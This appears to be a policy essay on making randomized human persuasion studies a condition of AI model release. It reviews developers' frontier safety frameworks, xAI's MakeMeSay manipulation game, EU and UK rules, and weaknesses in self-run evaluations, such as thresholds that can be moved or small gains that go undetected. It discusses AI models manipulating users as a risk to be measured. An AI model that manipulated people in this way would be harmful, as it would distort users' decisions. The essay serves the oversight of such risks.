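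Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the card for its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to October 13, 2026. Matching Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a poor standard for judging that model. A more useful card would give the effect compared with the non-AI baseline, the number of new participants, and the alert threshold.

### Small gains that add up

Small gains from one release to the next can add up to a large one without any study detecting them. Suppose a company's first chatbot moves people 6 points more than a leaflet does, each new version adds 2 points, and the company has decided that 15 points should trigger a warning.

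| Version | Effect compared with the leaflet | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | | |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| F | 16 | 2 | 10 |

Suppose each study compares two successive versions, with 210 new people per version and a standard deviation of 25 points. Each study then has only about a 13% chance of detecting the 2-point gain, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. A study of the same size that compared version F directly with version A would have a 98% chance of detecting the 10-point gain.

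Google DeepMind's rules partly avoid this problem. They define the critical level against a world without generative AI, so the 16 points would count in full. Under version 3.1 of the framework, the company decides whether a new model needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last model it fully assessed, not just with the previous one. Several small steps should therefore eventually trigger a new assessment.

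The problem can return in three ways. One is through comparison with competitors. If five companies each argue that their own release adds little risk because the other four sell equally persuasive models, together they can raise the total risk without anyone being responsible for it.

The company can also move the alert threshold. Version 3.1 allows it to update the threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This can be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy. But when the company doesn't publish the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it was changed to correct a mistake or for the company's convenience. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this was also the first version that the company published without a press release.

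A rule change has already affected a result for another danger, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for these weapons, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, because the company had revised its framework to measure expected real-world harm rather than mainly capability. The two results are therefore not directly comparable. The company kept its safeguards in place anyway.

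Finally, the baseline can change. If a company replaces its flashcards with better ones, the measured effect will shrink. Testing each new model alongside a fixed set of cards and a fixed older model would reveal such changes.

### What other developers do

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. OpenAI could not release a model if any of these risks remained "high" after safeguards. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. It now handles the risk through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

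The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last condition worst, since influence usually builds slowly and people can change their minds back. Google DeepMind similarly recommends against very costly security for a highly manipulative model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

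The argument is weaker for single actions, since a person who hands over their savings or votes on election day can't undo it. Investigations of misuse also begin only after people have started using the model, and they are better at finding organized campaigns than at detecting a model's slight influence on millions of ordinary users.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still includes harmful manipulation as a risk but tests for it without people. The company uses a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret word without saying it first. The attacker loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older, smaller Grok model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI reasons that a model which does badly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion.

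A low score on MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a word, shouldn't reassure anyone that a model is unpersuasive. Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, but in Costello and colleagues' experiments it raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20.9 points on a 100-point scale. Tricking a model into saying a word and convincing a person with arguments are apparently different skills, so the game could miss a very persuasive model.

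Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 nor Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be risky but considered the capability too poorly understood for a commitment. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### Rules in the European Union and Britain

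Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, so a randomized study could be useful evidence in a case. But Article 5 doesn't require developers to run one.

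The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a condition of release. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess, and it commits them to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. It mentions human uplift studies as one method, but developers can choose others, and they also define the risk levels they will accept.

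Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. OpenAI therefore committed in Europe to assessing a risk it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute has more experience with large human studies than most developers. It ran the trials on personal advice and on relationship-seeking chatbots, and it funded the comparison with expert persuaders. Companies let it test some models before release, but it isn't a regulator and can't block a release. Its studies can still influence a company's decision if they find an effect that the company's own tests missed.

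### Human trials for other dangers

Human studies have had a clearer role in release decisions when the risk is biological weapons. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Partly because of this result, Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that the model gave a dangerous amount of help, and released it with stricter safeguards.

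Google DeepMind used a laboratory trial run by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and partly funded it. This was probably the 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were preliminary and concerned an older model, so Google DeepMind considered them alongside multiple-choice questions, expert testing and other evidence.

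Weapons are easier to fit into this process than manipulation. Researchers can list the steps an attacker must complete and test whether novices complete similar ones. Manipulation has no such list, because the same conversation might cost one person her savings and leave another unaffected.

#### STREAM and the reporting of results

Outsiders can learn little from even a good trial if the developer reports it in a sentence. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard to address this, in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer should report what a test measures and why it is relevant to the threat, how the developer ran the test and got the best performance out of the model, the results and human baselines, and how the results affected the decision. The standard includes a three-page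 template.

The standard doesn't cover manipulation, but the same questions apply. The Gemini 3 Pro report answers many of them by describing the threat, the groups, the instructions, the outcomes and the ethical review. It leaves out the value of the alert threshold and the number of people who talked with each model. Readers need both to judge whether the study could have changed the decision. The summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves out nearly everything except the largest odds ratio.

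Some reporting on other risks is even less detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' tests, found that Meta's account of Llama 4's cyberattack abilities had minimal detail and no quantitative results.

### The case for making a study a condition of release

Studies of people provide the most direct evidence of how a model affects them. Cheaper substitutes have erred in both directions. xAI's game made a persuasive model look weak, while Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often with no detectable increase in its effect. A developer that relied on either measure could overlook a real danger or spend months fixing something that barely matters.

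Making these studies a condition of release would also change companies' incentives. Today, a company that runs a careful study risks bad publicity that a competitor can avoid by running none. Requiring a study from every developer of a highly capable model would remove this disadvantage. Google DeepMind similarly expects safeguards in general to protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

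Timing also matters because once millions of people use a model every day, withdrawing it is difficult and any harm has already begun. People can't use a document published after a release to question that release beforehand. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without its safety report, which critics called a violation of public commitments. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 likewise describes a model that was already available to the public.

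### The case against

The usual objection, that these studies would delay a release, is weak for studies of a single conversation. Online platforms can recruit 9,600 people fairly quickly, and paying them £12 an hour for 15-minute sessions would cost about £29,000. A sample of that size is enough to measure the difference between two groups to within about 1 point on a 100-point scale. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro while it was still developing the model.

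The objection is much stronger for slow effects. A trial of dependence takes at least a month, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks. Google DeepMind dates its model cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. A month-long trial that began when 3.6 Flash came out would have ended after 3.7 Flash was released. If every version had to wait for such a trial, companies would either release far fewer versions or test one and assume the next few are similar.

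A study's results may not apply to the released model if the study tested an earlier version. Google DeepMind handles this by checking whether the final model is materially more capable than the one it tested. That check works when the risk depends on general ability. It could fail for persuasion, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

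The developer also evaluates its own model. A committee of outside academics approved the ethics of the Gemini study, but Google DeepMind chose the threat, the subjects, the sample size and the threshold, and interpreted the results. A company planning a release next week has a strong interest in finding "no significant difference". A legal condition for release that left all these choices to the developer could make matters worse, because the company could then present a weak study as official proof of safety.

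The most serious difficulty is that there is no agreed way to estimate severe harm from an experimental result. Suppose a study finds that a chatbot persuades 30 percentage points more people to choose a risky investment than a leaflet does. If only fraudsters use it this way and they reach 10,000 people, about 3,000 more people will make a bad choice than if they had read the leaflet. If another chatbot changes decisions by only half a percentage point but has 100 million users, it will affect 500,000 people. An alert threshold based only on the size of the experimental effect would flag the first chatbot and pass the second. To compare them properly, a company would also need to estimate how many people each chatbot will reach, how often someone will misuse it, and how much harm each bad decision would do.

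OpenAI's and Anthropic's choices are understandable, because if the threshold is largely arbitrary, a precise measurement doesn't make the decision much less arbitrary. But a company that drops the measurement still decides to release the model, with less information about how the model affects people.

### A condition that could work

These objections are stronger against a single pass-or-fail number than against a requirement to run a study. A regulator could require a short randomized study of every new flagship model, and of smaller models when a developer adds something likely to change how much they influence users, such as a more expressive voice or a memory of past conversations. The developer would have to publish the sample size and warning threshold before collecting data, and would pass only if the whole confidence interval was below the threshold.

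If a model failed, the developer could add a safeguard, such as an instruction to use only accurate claims, then test the model again and release it if it passed. Slower trials of dependence and wellbeing could run during a limited release, and the developer would have to report the results and respond to them by a set date.

An institute that doesn't sell models should run at least some of the studies. It should compare each new model with the same fixed material and older model, to catch gains too small to notice from one release to the next. Companies would have to keep that older model available to researchers after they stop offering it to customers.
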